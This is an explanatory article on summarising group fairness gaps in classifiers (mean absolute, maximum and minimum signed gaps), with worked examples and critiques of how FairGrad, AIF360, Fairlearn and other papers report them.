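# Mean absolute, maximum and minimum group fairness gaps: what each reveals about the worst-off group

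## Signed group gaps and the three numbers that summarise them

Group fairness criteria are used to judge whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, works worse for some groups of people than for others. An analyst splits a test set by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, computes the same rate for each group, and compares the results. When the comparison covers several groups, models and criteria, researchers condense the group rates into a few summary numbers. One such format uses three: the average size of the groups' gaps, the gap of the group that fares best, and the gap of the group that fares worst.

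Adult is a standard test dataset of 45,222 people, used to predict whether a person's yearly income is above or below $50,000. Researchers have used at least four definitions of what it means for a classifier to serve the women and men in it equally well. Accuracy parity holds when the classifier is right equally often in every group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose true label is the desirable one, such as an income above $50,000. Equalized odds requires it for each true label, so it also covers the low earners. Demographic parity holds when each prediction is equally frequent in every group, regardless of the true labels.

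The same model can be fair under one of these notions and very unfair under another. A classifier that predicts a low income for everybody satisfies demographic parity, because every group receives the same predictions. It also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, because it is wrong about all high earners and right about all low earners, whatever their gender. But it is more accurate for whichever gender has fewer high earners, so it fails accuracy parity. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) includes a constant predictor among its baselines on Adult. The predictor's gaps were zero under equalized odds and equal opportunity, but its average gap under accuracy parity was 0.102, compared with 0.057 for an ordinary linear classifier. Any statement about which group is worst off must therefore specify the fairness notion.

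### The signed gap

FairGrad trains classifiers by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. At each step, it lowers the weight of examples from advantaged groups and raises the weight of examples from disadvantaged ones. It allows negative weights, which Maheshwari and Perrot prove are sometimes necessary to reach accuracy parity.

Such a procedure needs a number for each group whose sign separates the advantaged from the disadvantaged. For accuracy parity, Maheshwari and Perrot use

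signed gap of a group = overall error rate − error rate of the group.

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the gap also equals the group's accuracy minus the overall accuracy. A group is advantaged if its gap is positive and disadvantaged if it is negative. The overall rate covers everyone in the data, so it weights each group by its group share, the fraction of people in that group.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 people in four groups, a classifier labels 834 people correctly, for an overall accuracy of 0.834.

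| Group | Group share | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Signed gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 430 of 500 | 0.86 | +0.026 | +0.0130 |
| B | 0.30 | 252 of 300 | 0.84 | +0.006 | +0.0018 |
| C | 0.15 | 117 of 150 | 0.78 | −0.054 | −0.0081 |
| D | 0.05 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | −0.134 | −0.0067 |

A group's gap depends on other groups as well as its own members. FairGrad works with any fairness notion whose gaps can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the groups' error rates. For accuracy parity, the constant is zero, the weight on a group's own error rate is its share minus one, and the weight on each other group's error rate is that other group's share. Group D's gap is then −0.95 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.22, which is −0.134 as before. Because group A's share is 0.50, each additional percentage point of error in A raises D's gap by half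 a point, even though nothing has changed for anyone in D.

Equalized odds requires more gaps than there are groups, because a classifier's error rate for a group can be low on one true label and high on the other. Maheshwari and Perrot compute one gap for each cell, which is a combination of a group and a true label. A cell's gap is the error rate among everyone with that label minus the error rate among the group's members with that label. Two genders and two income labels make four cells. High-earning women may have a negative gap while low-earning women have a positive one, in which case the "worst-off group" is high-earning women, not women in general.

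For equal opportunity, the cells are the same, but only those with the desirable label are informative. Maheshwari and Perrot set the gaps of the other cells to zero but still count them, which affects the averages.

Demographic parity also has one gap for each pairing of a group and a label, but here the label is the predicted one. The gap is the rate at which the group receives that prediction minus the rate for everyone. If 10 per cent of women and 20 per cent of all people receive the high-income prediction, women have a gap of −0.10 for that prediction. They also have a gap of +0.10 for the low-income prediction, because 90 per cent of women receive it, against 80 per cent of all people. "Advantaged" is an awkward word for women's position on the low-income prediction, and a reader who cares about the high-income prediction should look only at the gaps for that prediction.

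### Why the gaps balance

The last column of the table adds up to zero, and it would do so for any accuracies and any shares. Write pₖ for the share of group k, aₖ for its accuracy and a for the overall accuracy. Everyone belongs to exactly one group, so the shares add up to one and a = Σ pₖaₖ. It follows that

Σ pₖ(aₖ − a) = Σ pₖaₖ − a Σ pₖ = a − a = 0.

In terms of people, the classifier is right about 13 more members of group A than it would be if A had the overall accuracy, and about 1.8 more members of B. For C and D the corresponding figures are shortfalls of 8.1 and 6.7. The surpluses and shortfalls cancel because the overall accuracy is nothing more than the total of correct predictions spread evenly over everyone. (Group C's shortfall is the larger in people, even though D's gap is more than twice as wide.)

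The gaps cannot all be positive, because their weighted sum would then be positive, which contradicts the identity. By the same reasoning, they cannot all be negative. The maximum gap is therefore at least zero and the minimum gap at most zero, and both equal zero only when every gap is zero.

Under equalized odds, the balance holds separately for each true label, and a group's share is its fraction of the people with that label. Under equal opportunity, the share is the group's fraction of the people with the desirable label, which can differ a good deal from its fraction of the population. For example, a group that makes up a third of the data but a sixth of the high earners has an equal-opportunity share of one sixth.

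For the gaps to balance, the groups must not overlap and must cover everyone who enters the overall rate. If an analyst leaves out group A because its result is unremarkable, the remaining gaps no longer balance. Leaving out B as well makes every remaining gap negative.

The limit on the extremes can also be used to check published tables. For the constant predictor on Adult, under accuracy parity, Maheshwari and Perrot list a highest gap of 0.138 and a lowest gap of 0.067. Women and men together make up the whole test set, so the lowest gap cannot be above zero in any single run or in an average over runs. Their rows for a baseline called "Constrained" have the same defect. These lowest-gap entries are probably missing their minus signs, but that is an inference from the identity; the paper does not explain them.

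With only two groups the identity fixes how a difference between them splits into gaps. Let the smaller group have share p and the larger group 1 − p, and let the smaller group's accuracy trail by a raw difference d. If the larger group's accuracy is b, the smaller group's is b − d, and the overall accuracy is

p(b − d) + (1 − p)b = b − pd.

Subtracting the overall accuracy, b − pd, from each group's accuracy gives a gap of b − (b − pd) = +pd for the larger group and (b − d) − (b − pd) = −(1 − p)d for the smaller. If the smaller group makes up a fifth of the people and trails by ten percentage points, the larger group's gap is +0.02 and the smaller group's is −0.08. If the smaller group makes up only a hundredth and trails by the same amount, the gaps are +0.001 and −0.099. The larger group's gap is small because most people belong to that group, which keeps the overall accuracy close to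 its own. If the smaller group leads by d instead, both gaps change sign but not size.

The ratio of the two gap sizes, (1 − p)/p, depends only on the share p, as published results show. In *Fairness-aware Reweighting in Federated Learning*, Andrey, Erraji and Perrot adapted FairGrad to federated learning, in which several data holders train one model without pooling their records. They tested it on US census data for white and black residents of five states. For a classifier that always predicts the more common label, they report accuracy-parity gaps of 0.1218 and 0.0135 in size. The ratio is about 9.0, so p, the smaller group's share of the data, is about 0.10. The raw difference in accuracy between the groups is the sum of the two sizes, 0.1353. For an ordinary federated model on the same data, the gaps shrink to 0.0135 and 0.0015, and the ratio is again 9.

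### Three summaries of the gaps

Once every group or cell has a signed gap, the three summaries follow directly. Let K be the number of gaps.

- The mean absolute gap is (1/K) Σ |gapₖ|, the average size of the gaps after their signs are gone.
- The maximum gap is the highest signed gap, which belongs to the most advantaged group.
- The minimum gap is the lowest signed gap, which belongs to the most disadvantaged group.

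In the four-group example, the absolute gaps are 0.026, 0.006, 0.054 and 0.134, and their mean is 0.055. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling in the average. The maximum gap is +0.026, for group A, and the minimum is −0.134, for group D. The mean absolute gap weights all groups equally, so D has a quarter of the weight, although its 50 people have only a twentieth of the weight in the overall accuracy.

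Maheshwari and Perrot also train models under a looser condition, in which every gap must lie between −ε and +ε for a tolerance ε that the user chooses. The condition holds when the maximum gap is at most ε and the minimum gap is at least −ε, so a reader can check it from those two numbers. The mean absolute gap is not enough to check it, and Maheshwari and Perrot note that this mean differs slightly from the quantity they constrain.

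The cells that FairGrad fixes at zero for equal opportunity lower the mean absolute gap. For an ordinary linear classifier on Adult, Maheshwari and Perrot report a maximum gap of +0.0157, a minimum gap of −0.0893 and a mean absolute gap of 0.0263. The absolute values of the maximum and minimum add up to 0.1050. Dividing this sum by all four cells gives the reported mean, up to rounding, while dividing it by the two cells that can vary would give 0.0525. Their equal-opportunity means on datasets with two labels are therefore half as large as a reader who counts only women and men would expect. The reader would need to double them before comparing them with another paper's figures or with Maheshwari and Perrot's own accuracy-parity figures. The extra zeros don't affect the maximum and minimum gaps, because a zero cannot replace a positive maximum or a negative minimum.

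When demographic parity is measured with two possible predictions, each group has two gaps, one for each prediction, that are equal in size and opposite in sign. The group furthest from the overall rate, in either direction, therefore supplies both the maximum and the minimum gap, and the minimum is just the maximum with its sign reversed. To find out which group receives the desirable prediction least often, an analyst has to drop the gaps for the other prediction before taking the extremes.

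### The choice of reference

An analyst can measure gaps from the best group's rate instead of the overall rate, or from the unweighted mean of the groups' rates, which counts each group once whatever its size. Either choice changes the numbers in the four-group example.

| Reference | Value | A | B | C | D | Mean absolute | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.834 | +0.026 | +0.006 | −0.054 | −0.134 | 0.055 | +0.026 | −0.134 |
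| Best group | 0.860 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.080 | −0.160 | 0.065 | 0 | −0.160 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.795 | +0.065 | +0.045 | −0.015 | −0.095 | 0.055 | +0.065 | −0.095 |

Changing the reference shifts all four gaps by the same amount. The order of the groups therefore stays the same, with D worst off in every row, and the maximum and minimum gaps always differ by 0.160, the raw difference between A and D. When the best group is the reference, the maximum gap is zero by construction and the minimum gap is −0.160.

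With the unweighted mean as the reference, D's gap narrows from −0.134 to −0.095, although the classifier's accuracy for D is unchanged. D's low accuracy has a weight of one quarter in this mean, compared with one twentieth in the overall rate, so it lowers the reference more. The gaps now sum to zero without weighting, but their share-weighted sum is generally nonzero. For two groups, the gaps become +d/2 and −d/2 at any value of p, so the asymmetry between large and small groups disappears.

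The mean absolute gap is 0.055 in both the first and third rows, which is only partly a coincidence. Any reference between C's accuracy of 0.78 and B's of 0.84 has two groups above it and two below. Raising the reference within that range increases the lower groups' absolute gaps by as much as it reduces the upper groups', so the mean stays the same. The mean is larger for references outside that range, such as the best group's accuracy.

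The better reference depends on what the gap is for. The overall rate is easy to interpret as the accuracy a randomly chosen person can expect, but a dominant group largely determines it and so can hardly have a large gap. The unweighted mean counts every group equally, which makes it sensitive to small groups. If the classifier gets two more of D's 50 members right, the unweighted mean rises by a full percentage point and every other group's gap falls by that much, while the overall rate rises by 0.2 points.

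Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing disparities between groups, offers two of these references as settings of its `difference()` method, according to the current documentation. The default, `between_groups`, corresponds to the best-group reference and returns the highest group value minus the lowest, which would be 0.160 in the example. An older guide, Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, defines demographic parity difference in the same way, as the highest group rate of positive predictions minus the lowest. The other setting, `to_overall`, returns the largest absolute difference between a group's value and the overall value, here 0.134. The method has no setting for the unweighted mean of the groups.

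Neither setting returns a signed gap. A result of 0.134 from `to_overall` could come from a small group far below the overall accuracy or from one far above it. A user who wants the signs can subtract the library's `overall` value from its `by_group` values in one line of code. The functions `group_max` and `group_min` return the highest and lowest values of the rate the user supplies, so the highest value belongs to the best-off group if that rate is accuracy, but to the worst-off group if it is an error rate. FairGrad's definition avoids this ambiguity by subtracting the group's error from the overall error, so a positive gap always means that the group's accuracy is above the overall accuracy.

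### Where the format appears

The appendix tables of *FairGrad* report the three numbers side by side, with one row per training method and fairness notion. Each number is an average over five runs, given with a standard deviation. The figures in the main text plot only the mean absolute gap against accuracy. Elsewhere, a single unsigned number is more common. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists the summaries that research papers and software tools use for disparities among many groups, none of which keeps the direction of a gap. They include the highest value minus the lowest, the ratio of the two, the largest absolute distance from the mean, and the mean absolute deviation. The mean absolute deviation is the mean absolute gap with a different reference, the unweighted mean of the groups.

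Andrey and colleagues also report an average, a minimum and a maximum for each model, but they calculate all three from absolute gaps rather than signed ones. Their minimum is therefore the gap of the group closest to the overall rate. In the four-group example, the minimum would be B's 0.006 and the maximum would be D's 0.134. Under equal opportunity, their minimum is 0.0000 in every row, for fair and unfair models alike, because the cells that FairGrad fixes at zero are always the smallest.

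## The mean absolute gap

An average of the signed gaps does not measure unfairness. It is zero for every classifier if each gap is weighted by its group's size, because the positive and negative gaps cancel. It is also zero if the gaps are weighted equally and the groups are the same size. For example, two groups of 500 people with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.65 have gaps of +0.15 and −0.15. When group sizes differ, the equally weighted average only shows whether accuracy tends to rise or fall with group size. In the four-group example, it is −0.039 because the small groups do worse, and this understates the gaps of both C (−0.054) and D (−0.134).

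Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, so the mean absolute gap is zero only if every group has the overall rate.

### Cancellation in AIF360's average odds difference

AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, has two measures that compare an unprivileged group with a privileged group on true and false positive rates. Differences with opposite signs can cancel out in one measure but not in the other. The true positive rate is the fraction of people with the desirable true label who receive the desirable prediction. The false positive rate is the fraction of people without that label who receive the desirable prediction. The current AIF360 documentation defines `average_odds_difference`, the measure that allows cancellation, as the mean of the raw differences in the two rates, each calculated as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged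 group's.

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.80 for the privileged group and 0.60 for the unprivileged group, and the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.30. Subtracting the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's gives −0.20 and +0.20, which average to zero. Yet the classifier makes more errors of both kinds on the unprivileged group. It misses 40 per cent of the unprivileged people it should select, against 20 per cent in the privileged group, and wrongly selects 30 per cent of those it should reject, against 10 per cent. The differences cancel because a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate both mean more errors but produce differences with opposite signs.

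Equalized odds implies a value of zero, but a value of zero does not imply equalized odds, as the example shows. The documentation nevertheless states that "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) correctly says that zero means the two groups have the same sum of true and false positive rates, here 0.90. If the true positive rates are also equal, equalized odds holds. In April 2024, a user complained on AIF360's *Issues* page that the toolkit wrongly represents the measure as a relaxation of equalized odds.

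The absolute counterpart is `average_odds_error`, which an older version of the AIF360 documentation calls `average_abs_odds_difference`. It takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, and equals 0.20 in the example. AIF360 describes a value of zero the same way for both measures, and the description is correct for this one.

The signed version is still useful because its sign can show which group receives the desirable prediction less often among people with the same true label. If the unprivileged group's rate were 0.20 lower in both comparisons, the signed result would be −0.20. The absolute version would return 0.20 whichever group had the lower rates.

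When a contributor proposed adding an average odds measure to Fairlearn, one reviewer pointed out that AIF360's definition lets differences in true positive rates and false positive rates cancel. Another was surprised, since preventing this seemed to be the whole point of looking at the two rates separately. Fairlearn now has an `equalized_odds_difference` function that subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, separately for true positives and false positives. Neither difference can be negative, so they can't cancel. The function returns the larger difference by default, or their average with `agg='mean'`.

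### What the signs would have shown

The mean absolute gap ignores the sign of each gap, so it can be the same for a classifier that fails a small group as for one that favours it. The table shows the four-group example with every gap reversed and the overall accuracy unchanged at 0.834.

| Group | Group share | Original accuracy | Original gap | Reversed accuracy | Reversed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
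| A | 0.50 | 0.860 | +0.026 | 0.808 | −0.026 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.840 | +0.006 | 0.828 | −0.006 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.780 | −0.054 | 0.888 | +0.054 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.700 | −0.134 | 0.968 | +0.134 |

(The reversed accuracies are possible as rates, but not with exactly 1,000 people, because B would need 248.4 correct predictions.) The reversed gaps still balance, and the mean absolute gap is still 0.055. But D, with 5 per cent of the people, has gone from worst off to best off, and A, with half the people, is now worst off. The minimum gap is now −0.026 instead of −0.134.

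These two classifiers would appear as a single point in the main-text figures of Maheshwari and Perrot. A reader would need the maximum and minimum gaps to tell them apart.

With two groups, the mean absolute gap is half the raw difference between them. If the raw difference is d and the smaller group has share p, the two gaps have sizes pd and (1 − p)d, which add up to d for any p. A raw difference of ten percentage points therefore always gives a mean of 0.05. The minimum gap, however, can fall anywhere between 0 and −0.10, depending on the smaller group's share and whether that group trails or leads.

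The same reasoning applies to equalized odds with two groups and two true labels. For each label, the two absolute gaps add up to the raw difference. Averaging over the four group-label cells therefore gives half the average of the two raw differences, which is half of AIF360's `average_odds_error`.

### Dilution by many small gaps

A single badly served group has less effect on the mean absolute gap as the number of groups grows. Suppose K groups are equal in size, and one trails the others by 20 percentage points. Its gap is −0.20 × (K − 1)/K, and each of the other groups has a gap of +0.20/K.

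| Number of groups | Trailing group's gap | Each other group's gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.100 | +0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | −0.150 | +0.050 | 0.075 |
| 10 | −0.180 | +0.020 | 0.036 |
| 20 | −0.190 | +0.010 | 0.019 |
| 50 | −0.196 | +0.004 | 0.008 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the trailing group's gap widens because the group has less influence on the overall rate, but the mean absolute gap falls by more than 90%.

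If K gaps have a mean absolute value of m, the largest absolute gap can be anywhere from m to Km, the total size of all the gaps. This range matters when a paper gives only the mean. Maheshwari and Perrot fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet18 to predict age from photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute. FairGrad reduced the mean absolute gap under equalized odds from 0.0843 to 0.0506. The results for this experiment include no maximum or minimum, so the gap for the worst combination of race and age category could have widened even though the mean fell.

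Researchers can avoid dilution by adding up the gaps instead of averaging them, but then the total grows with the number of groups. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting deepfake videos of people talking, sums the groups' absolute gaps from the overall false positive rate. On this measure, the Xception detector scores 51.11 per cent after training on demographically imbalanced data and 41.05 per cent after training on balanced data. Because these are totals, the typical gap is much smaller.

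### Dilution by empty cells

The zeros that FairGrad assigns to undesirable labels under equal opportunity dilute the mean in the same way, even though they are not measured gaps. The effect is largest when a reader compares fairness notions. The table starts from the mean absolute gaps that Maheshwari and Perrot report for the linear model they trained on Adult without any fairness method. The other columns are calculated from those gaps.

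| Notion | Reported mean absolute gap | Gaps counted | Total size of gaps | Raw differences in the total | Average raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 0.0571 | 2 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.114 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0453 | 4 | 0.181 | 2 | 0.091 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.0263 | 4 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |

By the reported means, the model is less than half as unfair under equal opportunity as under accuracy parity, but the raw differences between women and men are 0.105 and 0.114 respectively, only 8 per cent apart. Equal opportunity has the smallest of the three means, but its raw difference is larger than the average for equalized odds.

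On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that the same study used to predict whether a person is smiling, the distortion understates how much larger the gap is under equal opportunity than under accuracy parity. The unconstrained linear model has a mean absolute gap of 0.0204 under accuracy parity and 0.0387 under equal opportunity, which is about twice as large. Multiplying the first by two and the second by four gives raw differences of about 0.041 and 0.155, so the equal opportunity difference is nearly four times as large.

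Methods can be compared safely under the same fairness notion and on the same dataset, because each method's total is divided by the same number. FairGrad's equal-opportunity mean on Adult, 0.0053, is a fifth of the unconstrained model's, whether or not the empty cells are counted. The empty cells dilute the mean more when there are more labels. If one label in ten is desirable, the mean is a tenth of the mean over the informative cells alone.

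Empty cells also weaken a check that Maheshwari and Perrot make on CelebA. They trained models with various tolerances ε, found that the mean absolute gap never exceeded ε, and took this as a sign that FairGrad respects its constraints well. For equal opportunity with two groups and two labels, a mean of exactly ε implies that the absolute values of the two informative gaps add up to 4ε, so at least one gap must be 2ε or wider. If both gaps are within the tolerance, the mean is at most ε/2, so a mean between ε/2 and ε shows that at least one gap exceeds the tolerance.

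### Equal weight or weight by size

An analyst could instead weight each absolute gap by group share. In the four-group example, this gives 0.0130 + 0.0018 + 0.0081 + 0.0067 = 0.0296, a little over half the equally weighted mean of 0.055. Weighting by size lowers group D's share of the total from 61 to 23 per cent and raises group A's from 12 to 44 per cent.

The equally weighted mean is the expected size of the gap for a randomly chosen group, and the size-weighted mean is the expected size for a randomly chosen person's group. For two groups, the size-weighted mean is 2p(1 − p)d. When the groups are equally large, this is d/2, as before. When the smaller group has 1 per cent of the people and trails by ten percentage points, it is 0.002, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. Severe failures in very small groups therefore barely affect the size-weighted mean.

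The size-weighted mean has an advantage when the choice of groups is somewhat arbitrary. If an analyst splits group A into two groups of 250 people, both with an accuracy of 0.86, the size-weighted mean stays at 0.0296, but the equally weighted mean drops from 0.055 to 0.049, although no prediction has changed. Equal weighting also gives the groups with the least certain rates as much weight as the others, and chance errors in those rates tend to increase the mean absolute gap.

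Equal weighting is the better default for studying the worst-off group, because that group is often small. But the result then depends on how finely the analyst divides the population, so the analyst has to list the groups alongside the mean.

### Giving large gaps more weight

The mean absolute gap belongs to a family of averages that differ in how much they emphasise large values. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, used this family to organise the many summaries of group disparities in research on natural language processing. For positive numbers v₁ to vₙ, the generalised mean with power p (here an exponent, not a group share) is

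Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ vᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

A power of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and a power of 2 gives the root mean square. Raising the power never lowers the result, which approaches the largest value as the power goes to infinity. For the four absolute gaps in the example, 0.026, 0.006, 0.054 and 0.134, the formula gives the following values.

| Power | Summary | Value | D's part of Σ vᵢᵖ |
|---|---|---|---|
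| 1 | Mean absolute gap | 0.055 | 61% |
| 2 | Root mean square gap | 0.073 | 83% |
| 4 | (no common name) | 0.095 | 97% |
| ∞ | Largest absolute gap | 0.134 | 100% |

Raising the gaps to a higher power before averaging them reduces dilution. For the 20 equal groups with one trailing by 20 percentage points, the mean absolute gap is 0.019, the root mean square is 0.044 and the largest absolute gap is 0.19. With only two groups, the root mean square also depends on group sizes. For a raw difference of ten percentage points, it is 0.05 if the groups are equally large and 0.07 if one has 1 per cent of the people.

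The direction of the gaps is lost whatever power is used, so every entry in the table, including the last, would be the same for the sign-reversed classifier. The last entry is the largest absolute gap, which Han and colleagues call the "max gap", and it can belong to either the most disadvantaged group or the most advantaged.

Averaging the groups' rates themselves, which Han and colleagues call scores, preserves direction. Negative powers then emphasise the lowest scores, and a power of minus infinity returns the minimum. Han and colleagues cite a competition on detecting toxic comments that aggregated group scores with a power of −5. In the four-group example, this power gives 0.779 for the original accuracies and 0.861 for the reversed ones, although the two classifiers have the same mean absolute gap. However, the result no longer measures disparity alone, because lowering every group's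 accuracy by the same amount also lowers the result.

Han and colleagues recommend scores when the aim is to help the worst-performing group, and gaps or ratios when the aim is equality between groups. They also describe a weighted version of the formula, citing work by Kearns and colleagues that gives larger groups more weight. As printed, the weighted formula divides by n even though the weights already add up to one. For four gaps with equal weights and a power of 1, it would return a quarter of the ordinary mean, so the extra division is probably a mistake.

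When there are several true labels, the framework first summarises the gaps across groups for each label, then summarises the results across labels. The two steps can use different powers. In their experiments on predicting 28 professions from biographies, Han and colleagues added up the gaps in true positive rate across four groups with equal weight, then took the root mean square across professions to emphasise the less fair professions. FairGrad's equalized-odds mean uses a power of 1 in both steps.

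Binary aggregation, one option for the second step, uses only the positive label and doesn't divide by the number of labels, so it would avoid the dilution by empty cells.

Because such choices change the result, Han and colleagues propose a checklist of what to report:

- statistics of the dataset, such as the joint distribution of labels and groups and the size of each subset;
- the evaluation metric, such as the true positive rate;
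- the basic unit, which may be a score, a gap or a ratio;
- the function that aggregates across groups, with the reason for choosing it;
- the function that aggregates across labels, with the reason for choosing it.

The first item would help readers of the FairGrad tables, because Maheshwari and Perrot give the total size and features of the Adult dataset but not the number of women and men or their shares among high earners. However, the checklist defines a gap as an absolute value, so a paper could complete all five items without revealing which group is worst off.

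### A 2026 example from healthcare

Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use the mean absolute deviation to train and evaluate models. Their models predict how much each patient would benefit from a care resource, and an allocation procedure then distributes the resource under a budget. They compute each group's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true benefit), then take the mean absolute deviation of these errors from their unweighted mean.

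One experiment compares Black and non-Black patients in data on 48,784 patients, 11.4 per cent of whom are Black. Wang and Chen trained a neural network only for the quality of the resulting allocations, and its mean absolute deviation was 71.0. Adding the deviation to the training objective reduced it to 27.2 without making the allocations worse. With two groups, the mean absolute deviation is half the raw difference between them, so the raw differences must have been about 142 and 54.

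Part of the improvement came from better predictions overall. The mean squared error over all patients fell from 270.3 to 144.5. If the deviation had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have fallen to 38.0. Training for accuracy instead of fairness reduced the deviation almost as much, to 27.3.

The mean absolute deviation does not show which group has the larger errors, and this matters greatly for the Black patients. Suppose the same group had the larger errors in every test. Before the fairness objective was added, the two groups' mean squared errors differed by 142 and averaged 270.3 when weighted by group size. If the predictions were worse for Black patients, their mean squared error was about 396 and that of the other patients about 254. If the predictions were better for Black patients, the figures were about 145 and 287. The mean absolute deviation is 71.0 in both cases.

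Wang and Chen also ran experiments on synthetic data where they could set the imbalance between two groups of equal size. For a model trained only for accuracy, the mean absolute deviation rose from 0.042 with no imbalance to 0.311 at the highest level they tested. It was above zero even with no imbalance because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative chance differences between the groups from canceling out.

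## The most advantaged group's gap

The maximum gap is the gap of the best-served group. It helps show whether an advantage is concentrated in that group, which the mean absolute gap cannot show. Each classifier in the table below has a mean absolute gap of 0.075 across four equally sized groups.

| Pattern | Signed gaps | Maximum gap | Best group's part of all positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group leads | +0.150, −0.050, −0.050, −0.050 | +0.150 | 100% |
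| Two lead, two trail | +0.075, +0.075, −0.075, −0.075 | +0.075 | 50% |
| One group trails | +0.050, +0.050, +0.050, −0.150 | +0.050 | 33% |

When groups are the same size, the positive gaps add up to half the sum of all the absolute gaps, here 0.15. A reader can then calculate the last column from the mean and the maximum. For groups of different sizes, the reader also needs the group shares. In the four-group example, group A's gap is +0.026, but A has 13 of the 14.8 surplus correct predictions, or 88 per cent.

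### Three meanings of "maximum gap"

Researchers use similar names for three different quantities. The table compares them for the four-group example and for the version with every gap reversed.

| Quantity | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest signed gap | 0.026 (A) | 0.134 (D) |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.134 (D) | 0.134 (D) |
| Highest group rate minus lowest | 0.160 (A and D) | 0.160 (A and D) |

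The maximum gap in Maheshwari and Perrot's tables is the highest signed gap. Han and colleagues use "max gap" for the largest absolute gap and "max difference" for the highest rate minus the lowest.

Within a single run, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is the maximum gap minus the minimum gap, and the largest absolute gap is the absolute value of whichever of the two is further from zero.

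### Why a large majority can hardly have a large positive gap

The formula for two groups also covers any larger number of groups if everyone outside the group in question counts as one group. A group with share p and accuracy b then has a gap of

(1 − p)(b − c),

where c is the accuracy of everyone else taken together. Since the lead, b − c, cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − p, and a group with 95 per cent of the people could not be more than five percentage points above the overall accuracy even if the classifier were wrong about everybody else. The next table assumes a more ordinary lead of 20 percentage points.

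| Majority's share | Majority's gap | Average gap of everyone else | Highest possible gap for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | +0.060 | −0.140 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | +0.020 | −0.180 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | +0.002 | −0.198 | 0.01 |

The maximum gap can therefore be small even when a minority is severely disadvantaged. For example, Maheshwari and Perrot's ordinary linear classifier on Adult has equal-opportunity gaps of +0.0157 and −0.0893. By the two-group formula, the worse-off gender makes up 0.0157/0.1050, or about 15 per cent, of the high earners.

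Conversely, a large maximum gap usually belongs to a small group. If the best-off group has share p, its surplus has to equal the combined shortfall of the others, and none of them can be further below the overall rate than the minimum gap. It follows that

p × maximum ≤ (1 − p) × |minimum|, so p ≤ |minimum| / (maximum + |minimum|).

Maheshwari and Perrot also divided the people in Adult into four groups by gender and race. Under accuracy parity, a linear model trained without any fairness method had an average maximum gap of +0.0985 and an average minimum gap of −0.0420. Its overall accuracy was 0.8451, so its accuracy for the best-served group averaged about 0.944. If the same group was best off in every run, that group made up at most 0.0420/0.1405, or about 30 per cent, of the test set.

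High overall accuracy also limits the maximum gap, because no group can be more than 100 per cent accurate. With an overall accuracy of 0.8451, no group's gap can exceed +0.1549, but a negative gap could in principle reach −0.8451.

### When the maximum rises and the minimum moves towards zero

An intervention can increase the maximum gap while bringing the worst-off group closer to the overall rate. Maheshwari and Perrot trained neural networks with three hidden layers on the four-group version of Adult, with and without FairGrad. The table shows the means and standard deviations of their equal-opportunity results over five runs.

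| Model | Accuracy | Mean absolute gap | Maximum gap | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.8373 ± 0.0123 | 0.0331 ± 0.0080 | +0.0183 ± 0.0045 | −0.1587 ± 0.0643 |
| FairGrad | 0.8341 ± 0.0053 | 0.0176 ± 0.0059 | +0.0302 ± 0.0272 | −0.0731 ± 0.0543 |

With FairGrad, the average maximum rose by 0.0119, while the average minimum moved 0.0856 closer to zero. The difference between the highest and lowest group rates fell from 0.1770 to 0.1033. The two middle groups also moved closer to the overall rate, and the combined size of their gaps fell from 0.0878 to 0.0375. To get these totals, multiply the mean absolute gap by the eight cells (four groups times two labels), which gives 8 × 0.0331 = 0.2648 without FairGrad and 8 × 0.0176 = 0.1408 with it, then subtract the sizes of the two extreme gaps.

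One possible explanation is that a small group overtook the majority. The hypothetical example below produces similar changes. Each rate in it is the fraction of a group's high earners that the model correctly classifies.

| Group | Share of high earners | Rate before | Gap before | Rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.021 | 0.58 | +0.003 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.079 | 0.56 | −0.017 |
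| G | 0.06 | 0.55 | −0.029 | 0.61 | +0.033 |
| H | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.179 | 0.50 | −0.077 |

Group E is best off before the intervention, but its gap is small because E is large enough to pull the overall rate close to its own. Afterwards, G is only three percentage points ahead of E, but the maximum gap is larger because G is too small to raise the overall rate much. All three small groups gain, and the maximum rises because of G, which was previously disadvantaged.

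The published figures are compatible with this explanation. The formula for the best-off group's share implies that a group that was best off in all five FairGrad runs could make up at most 0.0731/0.1033, or about 71 per cent, of the high earners. For the unconstrained model, the limit is about 90 per cent. If one group makes up 80 per cent of the high earners, for example, a smaller group must have been best off in at least one FairGrad run. Without the group sizes, a reader of the paper cannot tell whether this happened.

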